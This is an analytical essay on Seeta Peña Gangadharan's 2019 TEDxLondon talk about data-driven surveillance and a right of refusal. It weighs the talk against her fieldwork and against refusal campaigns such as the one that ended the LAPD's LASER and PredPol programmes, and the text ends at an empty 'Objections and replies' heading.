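# Seeta Peña Gangadharan's TEDxLondon talk "Technologies of Control and Our Right of Refusal"

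## What the talk says and how its argument runs

*Technologies of control and our right of refusal* is a short talk that Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a media and communications scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE), gave at TEDxLondon in 2019. It is about data-driven systems, which collect records about people and use them to sort, score, target or make decisions about them. Gangadharan calls these systems "technologies of control". She argues that they limit people's choices, especially those of poor or marginalised people, and that everyone has a right to refuse them. She means a moral and political right, and she cites no law for it.

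TEDx events are local conferences in the style of TED, the organisation behind the TED Talks. Local organisers plan and run them independently under a free licence from TED. The event where Gangadharan spoke took place on 18 May 2019 under the theme "Beyond Borders" (TEDxLondon, *Previous Events*), at the Royal Festival Hall (LSE, 2019). LSE's repository keeps her prepared remarks (Gangadharan, 2019) in a separate file from the video, and the spoken wording may differ from the text.

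### A former advocate of universal access

Gangadharan was an assistant professor when she gave the talk. She had joined LSE in 2015 from the Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America. At the institute she worked on digital inclusion, privacy and "big data", according to LSE's *Seeta Peña Gangadharan*. The institute focused on internet access, affordability and adoption until 2014, according to its *Impact Report*.

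Digital inclusion means policy and teaching that aim to give everyone internet access and the skills to use it. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance (NDIA), a US nonprofit, lists five elements: affordable and robust broadband, suitable devices, training, technical support, and online content that encourages self-sufficiency and participation. NDIA includes privacy in its definitions as something a digitally literate person understands, which leaves learners with much of the burden of protecting it.

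In the United States, the large public effort of those years was the Broadband Technology Opportunities Program, which Congress funded through the 2009 stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the programme. It received more than 2,800 applications and made 233 grants worth about $3.94 billion. According to NTIA's *The Broadband Technology Opportunities Program* (2010), $3.48 billion of that went into networks. Public computer centres got $201 million and projects to encourage broadband use got $250.7 million, so about 11 percent of the money went to giving newcomers access to computers and teaching them. The NYU Bernstein Conference's *Seeta Peña Gangadharan* (2019) lists the programme among the funders of Gangadharan's research.

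The programme did reasonably well by its own measures. *Social and Economic Impacts of the Broadband Technology Opportunities Program* (2014), an evaluation that NTIA commissioned from ASR Analytics, reports that grantees provided 3,300 new or upgraded computer centres and more than 46,000 workstations. It also estimates that broadband availability rose about 2 percent more in areas with network grants than in comparable areas without them. The evaluators warned that NTIA had chosen the sample of projects for variety, not at random, and that their estimates varied considerably with the method. Their six categories of user benefits included employment, education, health care and digital literacy, but not privacy, which had begun to trouble Gangadharan while the grants were still running.

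*Break up big tech* (Gangadharan, 2019), a blog post that accompanied the talk, described the programme as the last time the US government had paid close attention to digital citizenship. That description is now out of date, though the debate in Washington is still about who gets connected and who pays. Congress passed the $2.75 billion Digital Equity Act in 2021 to fund internet skills and access, and President Trump moved to cancel it in 2025. *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a federal judge ruled that a president cannot end the Act's programme alone, but that the government may not award its money on the basis of race. By late October, NTIA was on course for a December funding round, according to *NTIA ‘On Track’ for December Digital Equity Funding Round* (Neenan, 2026).

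### The course of the talk

Gangadharan begins by recalling the first time she connected to the internet, in 1992, in the computer room of her college dormitory. She felt excited and empowered. She then spent years advocating universal access because she believed, and says she still believes, that the internet is like air or water and that everyone deserves it.

Gangadharan says the internet has changed. It has become a huge industry that reflects a grossly unequal society. People generate more data than before, and computers are powerful enough to find patterns in it and predict what someone wants to do, buy or see. People no longer need to "go online", because connected devices can be anywhere and can link them up without their knowledge. She concludes that people now risk new levels of social control. She defines control as machines, and the people or institutions behind them, making it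 hard for a person to exercise free will, choose independently or have power over decisions in their own life.

Gangadharan's doubts about digital technologies date from 2011, when an instructor at an organisation that taught computer skills to low-income adults told her about one of the students. The woman had searched for her own name online as a fun exercise, and the first result was an old arrest record. That result defined her before she could define herself. Gangadharan points out that an arrest is not a conviction and that US police disproportionately target people of colour. She takes the story as a small piece of evidence that digital technologies amplify people's biases, contrary to the common view that they are neutral tools that bring progress.

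She then describes interviews that Our Data Bodies, a research collective she co-leads, held with nearly 140 people in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. Jill, in Charlotte, pleaded guilty to passing worthless cheques in 2003 and still finds only temporary or contract work. Bebop, in Detroit, has a foreclosure, a bankruptcy and a utility shutoff on record "for everybody to see". Mika, in Los Angeles, says public housing tenants have to show every year that they are still poor in order to stay. Gangadharan says the systems behind these stories "set us up for failure".

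She then asks what it would take to be digitally included "on our own terms". She says the interviewees' main answer is refusal, meaning that they will not accept data-driven systems on the terms that governments and companies present. They go to great lengths to correct data that puts them in the wrong category. They feed "noise" into systems to confuse them, or leave social media to avoid targeting and abuse. Some put their effort into human relationships and sharing resources instead.

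She thinks two things stop other people from learning from this. One is the belief that it can't happen to them, and the other is the habit of looking to technology for the solution, whether that means more data, fairer algorithms, more diverse technologists or kinder companies. She ends by asking the audience what form of civil disobedience they will practise, and suggests that exercising the right of refusal will define what it means to be an active digital citizen.

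### The argument in steps

Gangadharan does not set the argument out formally, as one would not in a talk of this kind. It comes to roughly this:

1. Data-driven systems can now predict and steer what people do, often without their choosing to take part.
2. The institutions that run these systems use them in ways that take choices away from people, and people who are already disadvantaged lose the most.
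3. Nobody is safely outside the reach of such systems.
4. People have a claim to make their own choices and to lead lives they value.
5. Better technology and better-behaved companies would not give that power of choice back.
6. Therefore everyone has a right to refuse these systems, and people should use it, alone and together.

Few listeners would dispute that people have a right to run their own lives. The rest of the argument needs more support than this short talk gives it, though some of its weak points matter less than they seem to.

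### The two figures

To show the size of the industry, Gangadharan says that Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Alphabet (Google's parent company) earned more than $800 billion in revenue in the last year. She gives no source or breakdown. Revenue shows only the companies' scale, and the figure is a little beside the point because none of the five appears in the stories of Jill, Bebop and Mika. The records that cause problems for them come from courts, lenders, utilities and a housing authority.

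The other figure, 2.5 quintillion bytes of data a day (a quintillion is a one with eighteen zeros), was old by 2019. It had appeared by November 2011 in *The Big Data Analytics Opportunity* (Taft, 2011), and IBM used it in a brochure for its data products. In *Tracing a data factoid*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2016) looked for the origin of a similar statistic. He found that IBM had been repeating the claim for years and suspected that newer versions were recycling it. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), a white paper from the market research firm IDC, put the world's data for 2018 at 33 zettabytes, or about 90 quintillion bytes a day, some 36 times the number in the talk. IDC counts copies as well as originals, and the storage company Seagate sponsored the paper, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

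Using an outdated number that is too low doesn't weaken Gangadharan's case, but neither total measures what she needs. IBM's includes data from climate sensors as well as phone locations and purchases, and the volume of data in the world is very weak evidence of how much of it describes a particular person, or who can use it against them.

### From a risk to a fact

Gangadharan's claims grow stronger as the talk goes on. Near the start, she says the growth of data "puts us at risk" of control, and that control "can" make independent choice difficult. After discussing the three cities, she says data-driven technologies "entrap us". Support for this stronger claim has to come from the interviews, but they most clearly show how people are burdened by records such as a conviction, a bankruptcy or a yearly proof of poverty. An employer could turn Jill away using only a paper file. The quotations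 better support Gangadharan's more careful claim that technology exacerbates a cycle of disadvantage.

The interviewees are also people "struggling to get by", so their experiences cannot show that the problem reaches everyone. To make that broader case, Gangadharan turns to dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a free trial that is hard to cancel. She then says that a nudge can become a shove in something as serious as voting in a national election. She names no election, company or technique, so the example cannot be checked. A campaign can hold data on voters and target advertisements at them without changing how anybody votes, but her example holds only if the vote, or at least the freedom of the choice, is affected.

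Gangadharan may not need this example, since a right can belong to everyone even if few people ever need to use it, as with the right to a lawyer. She probably includes it to persuade a comfortable London audience that they have something at stake.

### Refusing or repairing

Harm calls for some response, but it justifies refusing a system only if repair would fail, come too late or miss what is wrong, and the talk's examples differ on this. A search engine that puts an old arrest record at the top of the results could move it lower, which would resolve much of the complaint. In Mika's case, even a perfectly accurate and even-handed annual review would still make tenants prove that they are doing badly, so better data would only improve the thing Mika objects to. The case for refusal is strongest here, where the grievance is with the system's purpose. Refusal is also riskiest here, because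 a tenant who declines the review could presumably lose the home, a risk Gangadharan does not discuss.

Her own examples of refusal don't separate it clearly from repair. Correcting a wrong record is a repair, even if the person harmed has to do the work. But people who correct a record, like those who feed a system noise or leave it, decline to take the operator's terms as given. On this reading, refusal is compatible with her belief in universal access, because a right to connect with no right to say no would be close to a duty to connect. She never says this, but "on our own terms" is hard to make sense of otherwise.

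Her dismissal of the experts' remedies is the least supported part of the talk. She says that fairer algorithms, more diverse technologists and kinder companies "help us forget that we have the power to act". This is a claim about where people's attention goes, but she gives no example of anyone who stopped resisting because a reform was on offer. She also doesn't say that the reforms would fail.

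Gangadharan gives the missing reason in the blog post, where she objects that fairer design and stronger regulation both "concentrate power and choice in tech elites and political elites". This is a real argument, because a company that fixes its algorithm has also decided what counted as broken, and the people the algorithm sorts had no say. But it shows only that repair is not enough, not that repair gets in the way. The Los Angeles campaign against predictive policing that she praises in the same post used public records requests, a lawsuit and a demand for a government audit, all of which rely on official institutions doing their job.

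### Whose right it is

"Our right" could mean a right that each person holds or one that people hold as a group. Gangadharan wants it to mean both, and says people have the power "to act as individuals and act together". But she explains why refusal matters in terms of choice and leading lives we value, which fits an individual right better. Civil disobedience fits a group right better, but the term usually means openly breaking a law in protest, and closing a social media account breaks no law. In her blog post, she partly concedes this by saying that people need to reinvent civil disobedience for networked technologies.

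One person can leave a social network without asking anybody, but only a group can refuse the software that the local police use. If the group succeeds, it also decides for neighbours who wanted to keep the software. The talk doesn't explain who may refuse on whose behalf. LSE's profile of Gangadharan's research also treats the two kinds of refusal together, describing refusal as an exercise of "individual and collective agency". By 2021 she was less sure that the different kinds of refusal were connected. In her abstract for the University of Washington's *iSchool Research Symposium* (2021), she promised to explore, and also to question, what connects them.

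## The observation and interviews behind the examples

The talk's examples seem to come from two research projects. Gangadharan says that Jill, Bebop and Mika spoke to Our Data Bodies. The story of the woman and her arrest record probably comes from an earlier study of computer classes, which Gangadharan published as an academic article four years before the talk.

### In the computer classroom

Gangadharan (2015), in *The downside of digital inclusion*, asked what worries about privacy and surveillance came up when people learned to use the internet, and what risks they ran. She focused on "marginal internet users", her term for the members of historically marginalised groups whom digital literacy programmes typically target. Five organisations that taught computer skills agreed to take part, but one ran into financial trouble and closed. The remaining four were a citywide computer training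 centre, a senior centre, a local social movement organisation and a large public library system. All were in big cities in the north-eastern United States and served mainly low-income communities of colour.

Over eighteen months in 2012 and 2013, she observed 17 classes with 40 adult students and 5 teachers. She also did participatory action research, in which researchers work with the people or organisations they study and try to produce something useful to them. As part of this, she and the staff wrote three teaching tools about privacy, and more than 100 staff members joined the discussions. She estimated that these staff dealt with about 4,000 learners a year, but this figure indicates their experience, not the number of learners she studied. Much of what she reports about learners outside the 17 classes is therefore second-hand. She compared the staff's accounts with the learners' own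 where she could.

Teaching materials on privacy were scarce at the time. Gangadharan found that 8 of the 452 resources on digitalliteracy.gov, a collection that NTIA ran, dealt with privacy in January 2012, and 11 of 477 did in March 2013. None dealt with data profiling, which means using collected data to predict a person's behaviour or put them in a category.

The students were mostly hopeful that the internet would help them find work, help their children with school and keep in touch with family. They also expected surveillance, and they worried more about the welfare system than about companies. So few students at the training centre would do an exercise in emailing a local official that the staff made it optional. An instructor explained that people were "afraid they're going to get on a list".

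Yet in the specific cases in the article, people mostly lost personal information to companies. A man at the library typed his job history and contact details into a "free" résumé service, which asked for money on the last page. He couldn't pay, so he left without a résumé, and the service kept his details. A student at the training centre followed a link in an email about job searches and gave a date of birth, address and phone number. The student then got incessant calls about a distance education course.

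Gangadharan concludes that these users "had no choice but to depend upon broadband". In the abstract of the printed version, Gangadharan (2017) describes this broadband as "privacy poor, surveillance rich". Her point about dependence is strong because employers and public agencies were moving their applications online, but "no choice" is a little too absolute given her own observations. Some people gave up the internet, limited their use or asked a child or grandchild to go online for them. One man abandoned a Gmail registration when Google asked for his phone number. Presumably they couldn't refuse and still apply for the jobs and benefits that had moved online.

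In 2015 she proposed a conventional remedy. She wanted US regulators to build privacy into digital inclusion programmes, and thought this kind of policy might "offer the most hope". By 2019 she was objecting that regulation leaves power with political elites. The classroom study doesn't explain her change of emphasis, since it didn't test any regulation.

### Two accounts of an arrest record

In the article, an instructor at the computer training centre googled a student's name during a class exercise, and an arrest record from twenty years earlier came up as "a top result". In the talk, the student types the name herself with the instructor's guidance, and the record is the first result. These look like the same incident, since both accounts describe a class for low-income adults where a search for a woman's name turns up an old arrest, but Gangadharan doesn't connect the two.

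The dates don't quite match either. Gangadharan says in the talk that she had the realisation in 2011, but the fieldwork for the article took place in 2012 and 2013. The repository's abstract for the talk gives 2011 only as the year she began asking questions about surveillance, privacy and data profiling. She may have merged the start of her doubts with the story that best illustrates them, or heard the story before the formal study began.

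Most of these differences are unimportant. A search for the woman's name turned up a very old arrest among the first results, which is just as troubling if the record came second or third. Who did the search matters somewhat more. If the instructor did, a teacher brought up her past during a class, and a more careful exercise would have spared her the shock, though it would not have removed the record. The talk's version is neater because she finds the record herself when she first goes online.

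Neither account shows that the woman lost or was refused a job or a home because of the record. In the article, Gangadharan describes the search as "neither false nor duplicitous", so this is not a case of bad data. In the talk, she adds that other people had searched for names like the woman's "under the assumption of criminality", and so helped to define the woman. That is possible, because search engines learn from their users, but she offers no evidence that it happened here. She is more careful in the article, where she says only that the algorithms are opaque and that users train them in complex ways.

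### How Our Data Bodies worked

The second project had more money and a larger team. New America (2015) announced it in June 2015 under the title "Between Resignation and Resilience", with a grant of more than $700,000 from the Digital Trust Foundation. Facebook set up the foundation after losing a class action lawsuit, according to LSE's *Our Data Bodies*. Gangadharan was to lead the project with Virginia Eubanks of the University at Albany, who studies technology and poverty, and Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania, who studies marketing and privacy.

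The plan combined a participatory study in three cities with a national survey. For the study, the academics worked with the Center for Community Transitions in Charlotte, Allied Media Projects in Detroit, and the Los Angeles Community Action Network and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles. Their subjects included re-entry (life after prison), fair housing and public assistance. Local organisers were also on the research team. Allied Media Conference's *Power Not Paranoia!* (2017) lists Tamika Lewis with the Charlotte centre, Mariella Saba with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and Tawana Petty with the Detroit Community Technology Project.

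These three wrote the project's interim report, *Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba and colleagues, 2018), with Gangadharan and Eubanks. *Reclaiming our data* reports "nearly 135" in-depth interviews "to date" with residents of the three cities' most historically marginalised neighbourhoods. The talk's "nearly 140" came a year later, so the team had probably done a few more. By 2018 the funders also included the Institute of International Education, the Media Democracy Fund and the Mozilla Foundation. Facebook's connection to the original money is a little awkward, but any bias from it would probably favour data companies, and the findings don't favour them.

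The choice of partners is a bigger issue for interpreting the results. The team probably found many of its interviewees through these organisations or people close to them. Someone recruited through a group that campaigns against police surveillance is more likely than a neighbour to have thought about surveillance, and perhaps to resist it. This isn't a serious problem if the aim is to learn how a system affects people, but it makes it hard to say how most people respond.

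### What became of the national survey

The survey, which New America's announcement describes as covering low-income adults across the country, could have supplied what the interviews lacked. It seems to have become *Divided We Feel* (2018), by Turow, Hennessy and colleagues, although this too is an inference. The Digital Trust Foundation paid for that survey, New America administered the grant, and the authors thank Gangadharan and Eubanks for their advice.

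In January and February 2018, a research firm telephoned 1,499 adults of all incomes, with some extra interviews among people on low incomes. It asked how they felt about seven kinds of surveillance, four of which mainly affect poor people. Only one of those four, employers' use of credit histories in hiring, made a majority angry. Forty-nine percent were pleased that the government tracks where people buy groceries with food stamps, and 35 percent were angry. Fifty-five percent were pleased with landlords' databases of tenants' past behaviour. Political views predicted people's feelings much better than income did, even among poorer people who had been through hardship.

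This is discouraging for anyone who hopes most Americans will object to such systems once they hear about them. But Turow and colleagues measured feelings. They didn't measure how many people lose work or housing because of data, or how many refuse to hand it over, so we can't tell from their results how typical Jill, Bebop and Mika are.

A separate survey, Data & Society's *Privacy, Security, and Digital Inequality*, came closer to that question. It was again funded by the Digital Trust Foundation and drew on telephone interviews with 3,000 adults in late 2015. The researchers asked, among other things, whether identity theft and damage to reputation affected poorer adults differently. Data & Society lists Gangadharan among the advisers. According to Turow and colleagues' summary, people in households with incomes below $30,000 worried more than others about the loss or theft of their personal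 information and knew less about how others used it. These findings support part of what Gangadharan saw in the classroom, with a much larger and more representative sample.

### Old rules and new records

Jill's difficulties begin with the criminal law. People with convictions in the United States faced more than 44,000 legal restrictions, many of which kept them from jobs, housing and education, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Many states and cities stopped employers from asking about convictions on application forms, but background checks remained an obstacle. Data systems now let an employer who would never have gone to a courthouse order a check online and find a guilty plea from 2003. These checks sometimes attach the wrong person's record to an applicant, but Jill's record is correct. The quotation in Gangadharan's text doesn't explain how employers learned of her record, and Jill may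 have told them. Her case is consistent with the idea that cheap searches make a conviction affect people for longer, but it doesn't establish it.

Bebop's foreclosure, bankruptcy and utility shutoff were part of a disaster that hit much of Detroit. Center for Community Progress' *Tackling Vacancy and Abandonment* (2021) reports more than 78,000 mortgage foreclosures there from 2005 through 2014, or about 28 percent of the houses that could have had a mortgage. Authorities also foreclosed on 35.4 percent of the city's properties for unpaid taxes at least once between 2002 and 2019. A 1999 state law allowed them to take over and auction homes with unpaid taxes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Detroit battles tax penalties that create city of renters*.

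Unpaid water bills made this worse, because the city commonly added them to the owner's property taxes. Route Fifty's *One-Fifth of Detroit's Population Could Lose Their Homes* (2014) describes how a woman named Esters received a $4,000 water bill after a basement leak. She couldn't pay it, the debt was added to her taxes, and she was at risk of losing the house where her grandfather grew up. Although one office had to pass the debt to another, it was a policy that made water debt grounds for seizing a house.

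The use of data may have harmed people like Bebop most before any foreclosure. In her LSE blog post, Gangadharan describes how lenders used demographic data and data brokers to target areas, most of them Latino and African American, for subprime loans, which are risky and expensive loans to people with poor credit. If Bebop had one of these loans, a data system helped cause the loss of the home as well as record it. The quotation in the talk is about what happened later, when the foreclosure records were already public. Those records could well deter the next lender or landlord, though Bebop doesn't mention one who used them.

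Mika's example involves hardly any technology. Public housing is for people with low incomes, so the authority checks every year that tenants still qualify, and it could do that with paper forms. Scholars described such monitoring long before the talk. Turow and colleagues quote the political scientist John Gilliom, who wrote that caseworkers, fraud control agents, grocers and neighbours, along with "supercomputers", watched people on welfare. A computer could add to the burden by comparing a tenant's answers with other agencies' files, but Mika doesn't say this happened.

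Gangadharan used a better Los Angeles example in the blog post, the Coordinated Entry System. By her account, it "dictates whether someone is going to have a roof over her head", and the reasons for a denial can be unclear, which makes it hard to contest. Los Angeles would have been short of affordable housing without the system too, but in this example software helps decide who gets housing.

Sealing old records would probably help Jill a lot and Bebop somewhat, but not Mika, who has to supply new records every year.

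### Refusal and resignation

Gangadharan says in the talk that the interviewees' "primary response is refusal". But when Petty, Gangadharan and their colleagues described the same project a year earlier, they listed "resignation and resistance" together among the patterns they found across the three cities. They also wrote that people have to trade away their data to meet basic needs, which is close to the opposite of refusing.

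Other research gives more weight to resignation. In the computer classes, some people pushed back, but most of those who voiced anxiety about the internet's dangers "felt resigned and helpless". Three months after the talk, the Annenberg School for Communication (2019) published an interview study of low-income Americans who relied on smartphones to get online. The interviewees knew that companies and the government often watched them, and they generally seemed resigned to having little power. Turow and colleagues cite a 2015 national survey in which 58 percent of respondents counted as resigned.

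In that survey, "resigned" described people who wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but said they had come to accept that they had little. Because resignation is a belief about one's chances, the same interviewee could easily be resigned and still refuse, for example by giving a website a false birthday.

Gangadharan illustrates refusal by quoting Sam, a Detroiter who says "I don't think I've surrendered" to the idea that the people in charge will do whatever they like. This is good evidence that Sam isn't entirely resigned, but Sam doesn't mention having refused to do anything.

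Defining refusal very broadly could justify "primary", but it would make the claim nearly impossible to test. Gangadharan's list includes restoring human relationships and sharing resources, so almost anyone who dislikes a system and maintains friendships would count as refusing it. She doesn't say how many interviewees did any of these things.

People who refuse can risk more than losing a home. The smartphone users in the Annenberg School for Communication study sometimes changed what they did online to protect their privacy, which harmed personal relationships and meant giving up professional opportunities. For people already short of work, that is a lot to lose for a little privacy.

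Gangadharan's claim in the blog post is easier to accept. She says that individuals refuse technology "on a daily basis", and that making this refusal more organised "will take great effort". Some people do refuse, in small ways and when they can bear the consequences. If many others are resigned, organisers would have to persuade them that refusing could work, and the interviews don't show how often they would succeed.

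### What the stories can establish

The collective calls its method "storytelling as research", according to InterAccess' *Our Data Bodies*. It does not claim to be neutral, and says it studies how big data and surveillance "function as arms of white supremacy". Petty and colleagues say the project combines organising and capacity-building with "rigorous academic research". According to Allied Media Projects' introduction to the Digital Defense Playbook, a workbook that came out of the project, the team also wanted the conversations to ease the toll of profiling and help people build collective strength.

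Working this way makes sense because people with reason to fear officials may not tell a stranger on the telephone about their arrests or debts, and are more likely to talk to an organiser they know. Open conversation can also turn up things a questionnaire would miss, such as a student's fear of emailing the mayor, which few survey designers would have thought to ask about. Interviews can show how one problem leads to another, which a percentage can't. The drawback is that an interviewer who is also a campaigner may unintentionally draw out more stories of injustice and resistance than another interviewer would.

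More interviews of the same kind wouldn't settle how common these harms are or what causes them. Petty and colleagues write that data stays with their interviewees "far longer than more advantaged groups". This may be true, but they interviewed people in marginalised neighbourhoods, so to test the comparison they would need to follow better-off people with similar records. To find out what the technology itself adds, researchers could compare similar job applicants in places that do and don't put old court records online. Gangadharan acknowledged this limit in the classroom article, writing that the study "was not designed to show systematic effects".

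Some newer research covers similar groups of people but doesn't measure whether data systems harm them. The University of Michigan's Ford School reported in 2026 that nearly half of Detroit's seniors spend at least 30 percent of their income on housing. This shows that the hardship Bebop describes is still widespread, but not whether data systems make it worse. Al-Haque, Thompson and colleagues surveyed 60 technology users of varied racial, ethnic and gender identities and found discomfort with the use of personal data without consent. They asked about attitudes, so the results can't show whether anyone lost a job or a home.

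## Cases of refusal and what they show

Most of the refusals that Gangadharan lists in the talk protect a person without changing the system. Correcting a record changes one entry, but not the rule that made the entry matter. Feeding a system misleading data makes one person harder to predict, but it would spoil predictions about others only if a great many people did it. Someone who leaves a social network escapes some targeting and abuse, but the network keeps using everybody else's data. Rebuilding human ties doesn't directly change any system, though people who already help one another are probably easier to organise.

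Even self-protection is hard work. In 2020 the researcher Ana Pop Stefanija had 47 people keep diaries as they tried to find out what information social media platforms had about them. She describes the study in *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, a chapter by Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues. The participants wanted to be able to refuse data collection, profiling and automated decisions, but they ran into hidden settings, incomplete answers and files in formats they couldn't read. One wrote, "What could I have done: Refused?"

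### The 2020 chapter and the depot

Gangadharan (2020) developed the talk's idea in *Digital exclusion*, a chapter for a book on technology and democratic theory. She explained the chapter at the book's launch in early 2021, which Data & Society's *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory* records. Policymakers normally treat digital exclusion as a harm, such as lacking a connection or the skills to use one. She adds a kind that people choose when they shut themselves out of a system. She calls this "generative" because it can lead them to reimagine what technology should do in their lives.

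The chapter also links private refusal to collective refusal, which the talk does not do. Gangadharan takes the link from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea of "counterpublics", groups outside the dominant public debate who work out their grievances among themselves, then express them to everyone else and, "ideally, eventually", turn them into political power. Gaining that power is the difficult step. Most of the chapter's evidence comes from Detroit, where Gangadharan had hoped that opposition to facial recognition would gather momentum. By the launch, police and politicians were pushing back, and she said she had been more optimistic three years earlier.

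For Gangadharan, refusal is meant to let people decide together what kind of technological world they want to live in. In the abstract of *Digital Exclusion*, a related University of Cambridge talk, she writes that refusal does not "imply wholesale rejection" of devices or the internet.

*Technological Refusal When Our Bodies Are at Stake*, her essay for Responsible Data, describes another example near her home in London. The online grocer Ocado planned to run a depot directly behind her children's primary school, and residents feared noise, air and light pollution from hundreds of delivery trucks a day. They appealed to the local council, which revoked the planning licence in late 2020, and a court upheld the council's power to do so. Ocado was preparing an appeal when she wrote the essay.

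Calling this technological refusal stretches the term a little, since neighbours would object to the trucks whatever software dispatched them. The case is more useful for showing what refusal needs. The residents had two advantages that Jill, Bebop and Mika lacked: their elected council could withdraw permission, and they didn't depend on the depot for anything.

### How the Los Angeles campaign worked

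Gangadharan's main model of organised refusal is the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group based in the Skid Row neighbourhood of Los Angeles. According to its *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the group has existed since 2011 and seeks "abolition of the police state". It campaigned against two Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) programmes.

Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, began in one police area in September 2011. It had reached 16 of the city's 21 areas by the time of the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). LASER sent extra patrols to crime hot spots and ranked people through its Chronic Offender Program. Analysts originally gave a person five points each for gang membership, parole or probation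 status, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. They added a point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years, which police staff described as a recorded interview connected with a gun incident. The 12 people with the most points went on the area's list, and officers got a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and vehicles.

From 2017, each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years added five points, so people could move up the list without being convicted.

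The other programme was PredPol, commercial software that predicted crime in plots 500 feet square. The department signed a contract for it in 2011, according to BuzzFeed News.

Gangadharan recounts in her blog post that by 2016 Coalition members were going every week to "shut down" meetings of the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department. They filed public records requests and sued the city when it denied them. In May 2018 the Coalition published a critical report and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The commission heard from the group at a special meeting that July and ordered the review three weeks later.

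The department began making concessions before the review was finished. After the July meeting, it told its areas to stop entering data in the chronic offender database, and in August it stopped issuing the lists. The public learned of this only the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

The inspector general reported in March 2019 that different areas chose and tracked "chronic offenders" inconsistently, with little central oversight. Crime had generally fallen where police presence rose, but the detailed results were mixed, and the office warned against drawing strong conclusions. The department couldn't show that LASER worked. The findings also complicated the critics' case a little, because most people on the lists had few or no recorded contacts with police, and officers often reported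 that they couldn't find the people listed. The records were too poor to show how much harm the lists did.

The inspector general recommended fixes, and the department was already planning narrower selection rules and a way to appeal. On 9 April 2019, commissioners questioned the data programmes at a meeting attended by protesters. The next day, the police chief, Michel Moore, and other leaders ended LASER altogether. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the data was "inconsistent". Moore cited criticism and doubts about the programme's fairness, according to ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*.

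LASER is the best evidence that organised refusal can work. The police dropped the programme even though a repaired version was available, they acknowledged the public's concerns, and there was no budget crisis that could explain the decision instead. But the Coalition had help from an auditor who wanted to improve the programme, and it is hard to say whether the protests would have succeeded without the audit, or whether they were needed to bring it about.

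The end of PredPol is harder to interpret. In October 2019 the department was only scaling it back, and the Coalition's Hamid Khan told the crowd at a disrupted commission meeting that there was "no kinder, gentler predictive policing system", according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Khan had sent commissioners a letter from more than 400 academics who rejected the software. Moore ended its use in a memo of 15 April 2020. BuzzFeed News reported that Moore cited the city's finances in the pandemic, not the activists' concerns, while Khan credited the organising. Both could be partly right, since a department that must cut spending will find it easier to cut software with many opponents and no proven effect.

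### What the police use now

When the LAPD ended LASER, it said it would keep using data tools, and it has. Its recent disputes have been about automated licence plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles. In July 2026, amid pressure from activists, it paused its agreement with the surveillance company Flock Safety over data ownership and privacy (Fajardo, 2026, *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements*). The Police Commission then backed suspending the Flock cameras until there was more oversight and public input, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026).

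The suspension was part of a negotiation. Within two weeks the department was seeking a new Flock contract, as Barajas (2026) reported in *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?*. By October the commission had approved a new contract with a plate reader company, and two council members, including the council president, wanted the City Council to take up the decision, according to *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026).

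The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition still goes to commission meetings and teaches people to file records requests. According to its *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026), it is now widening its campaign to "real time crime centers", which combine plate reader data with other live feeds. The campaign ended two named programmes and made the department more cautious about a third, but after 15 years the police have not given up data-driven policing. Gangadharan's blog post, written in 2019, could cover only the encouraging part of this story.

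### Toronto and Australia

In *From access and transparency to refusal*, James, Hynes and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case for refusal as a public strategy. They prefer refusal to two common remedies, wider access and greater transparency, because those leave a system's purpose unquestioned. One of their main examples is #BlockSidewalk, a campaign in Toronto.

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced plans in 2017 for a high-tech district on Toronto's waterfront. It wanted to put standard mounts in public spaces for devices such as traffic counters and air monitors, and to let companies and others build products with the data. About 30 residents started a campaign to "put No on the table", and more than 1,000 people eventually joined. They worried about privacy, but they also objected to a private company running so much of city life, and no privacy policy would have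 resolved that objection.

Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, citing business concerns related to the pandemic. James and colleagues say that residents "successfully blocked" the project, but the evidence can't show that. The withdrawal came within weeks of the end of PredPol, with much the same official explanation. The campaign may well have made the project slower and less attractive, but there were good reasons for a property development to fail that spring anyway. Toronto's residents also had an easier task than the people on the LASER lists, because they were stopping a plan that nobody relied on yet.

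Australia's "Robodebt" shows what happens when people can't get out of a system. The federal government used this automated programme to look for welfare overpayments. It relied on averages, which could make people with irregular earnings appear to owe money when they didn't. The government then required recipients to disprove the debt, usually through cumbersome online portals. James and colleagues report that if people ignored the demand, the government could take money from their income or send private debt collectors, and that it recovered money from former claimants while their appeals were still under way.

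Robodebt ended after a scandal in the press, several official inquiries and a finding that it was unlawful. Refusing to pay protected hardly anyone. The scheme was stopped by the kind of institution that Gangadharan treats with suspicion in her blog post, but only after many people had paid debts they didn't owe.

James and colleagues also cite research by Redden and colleagues on government algorithms that officials cancelled or halted. Officials' reasons included bias and other negative effects, and they had repeatedly failed to consult the public, especially the people most affected. This suggests that objections can work, and that governments could hear them earlier and at lower cost. But a collection of cancelled systems leaves out those that survived opposition, so it doesn't show how often refusal succeeds.

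### Objections and replies

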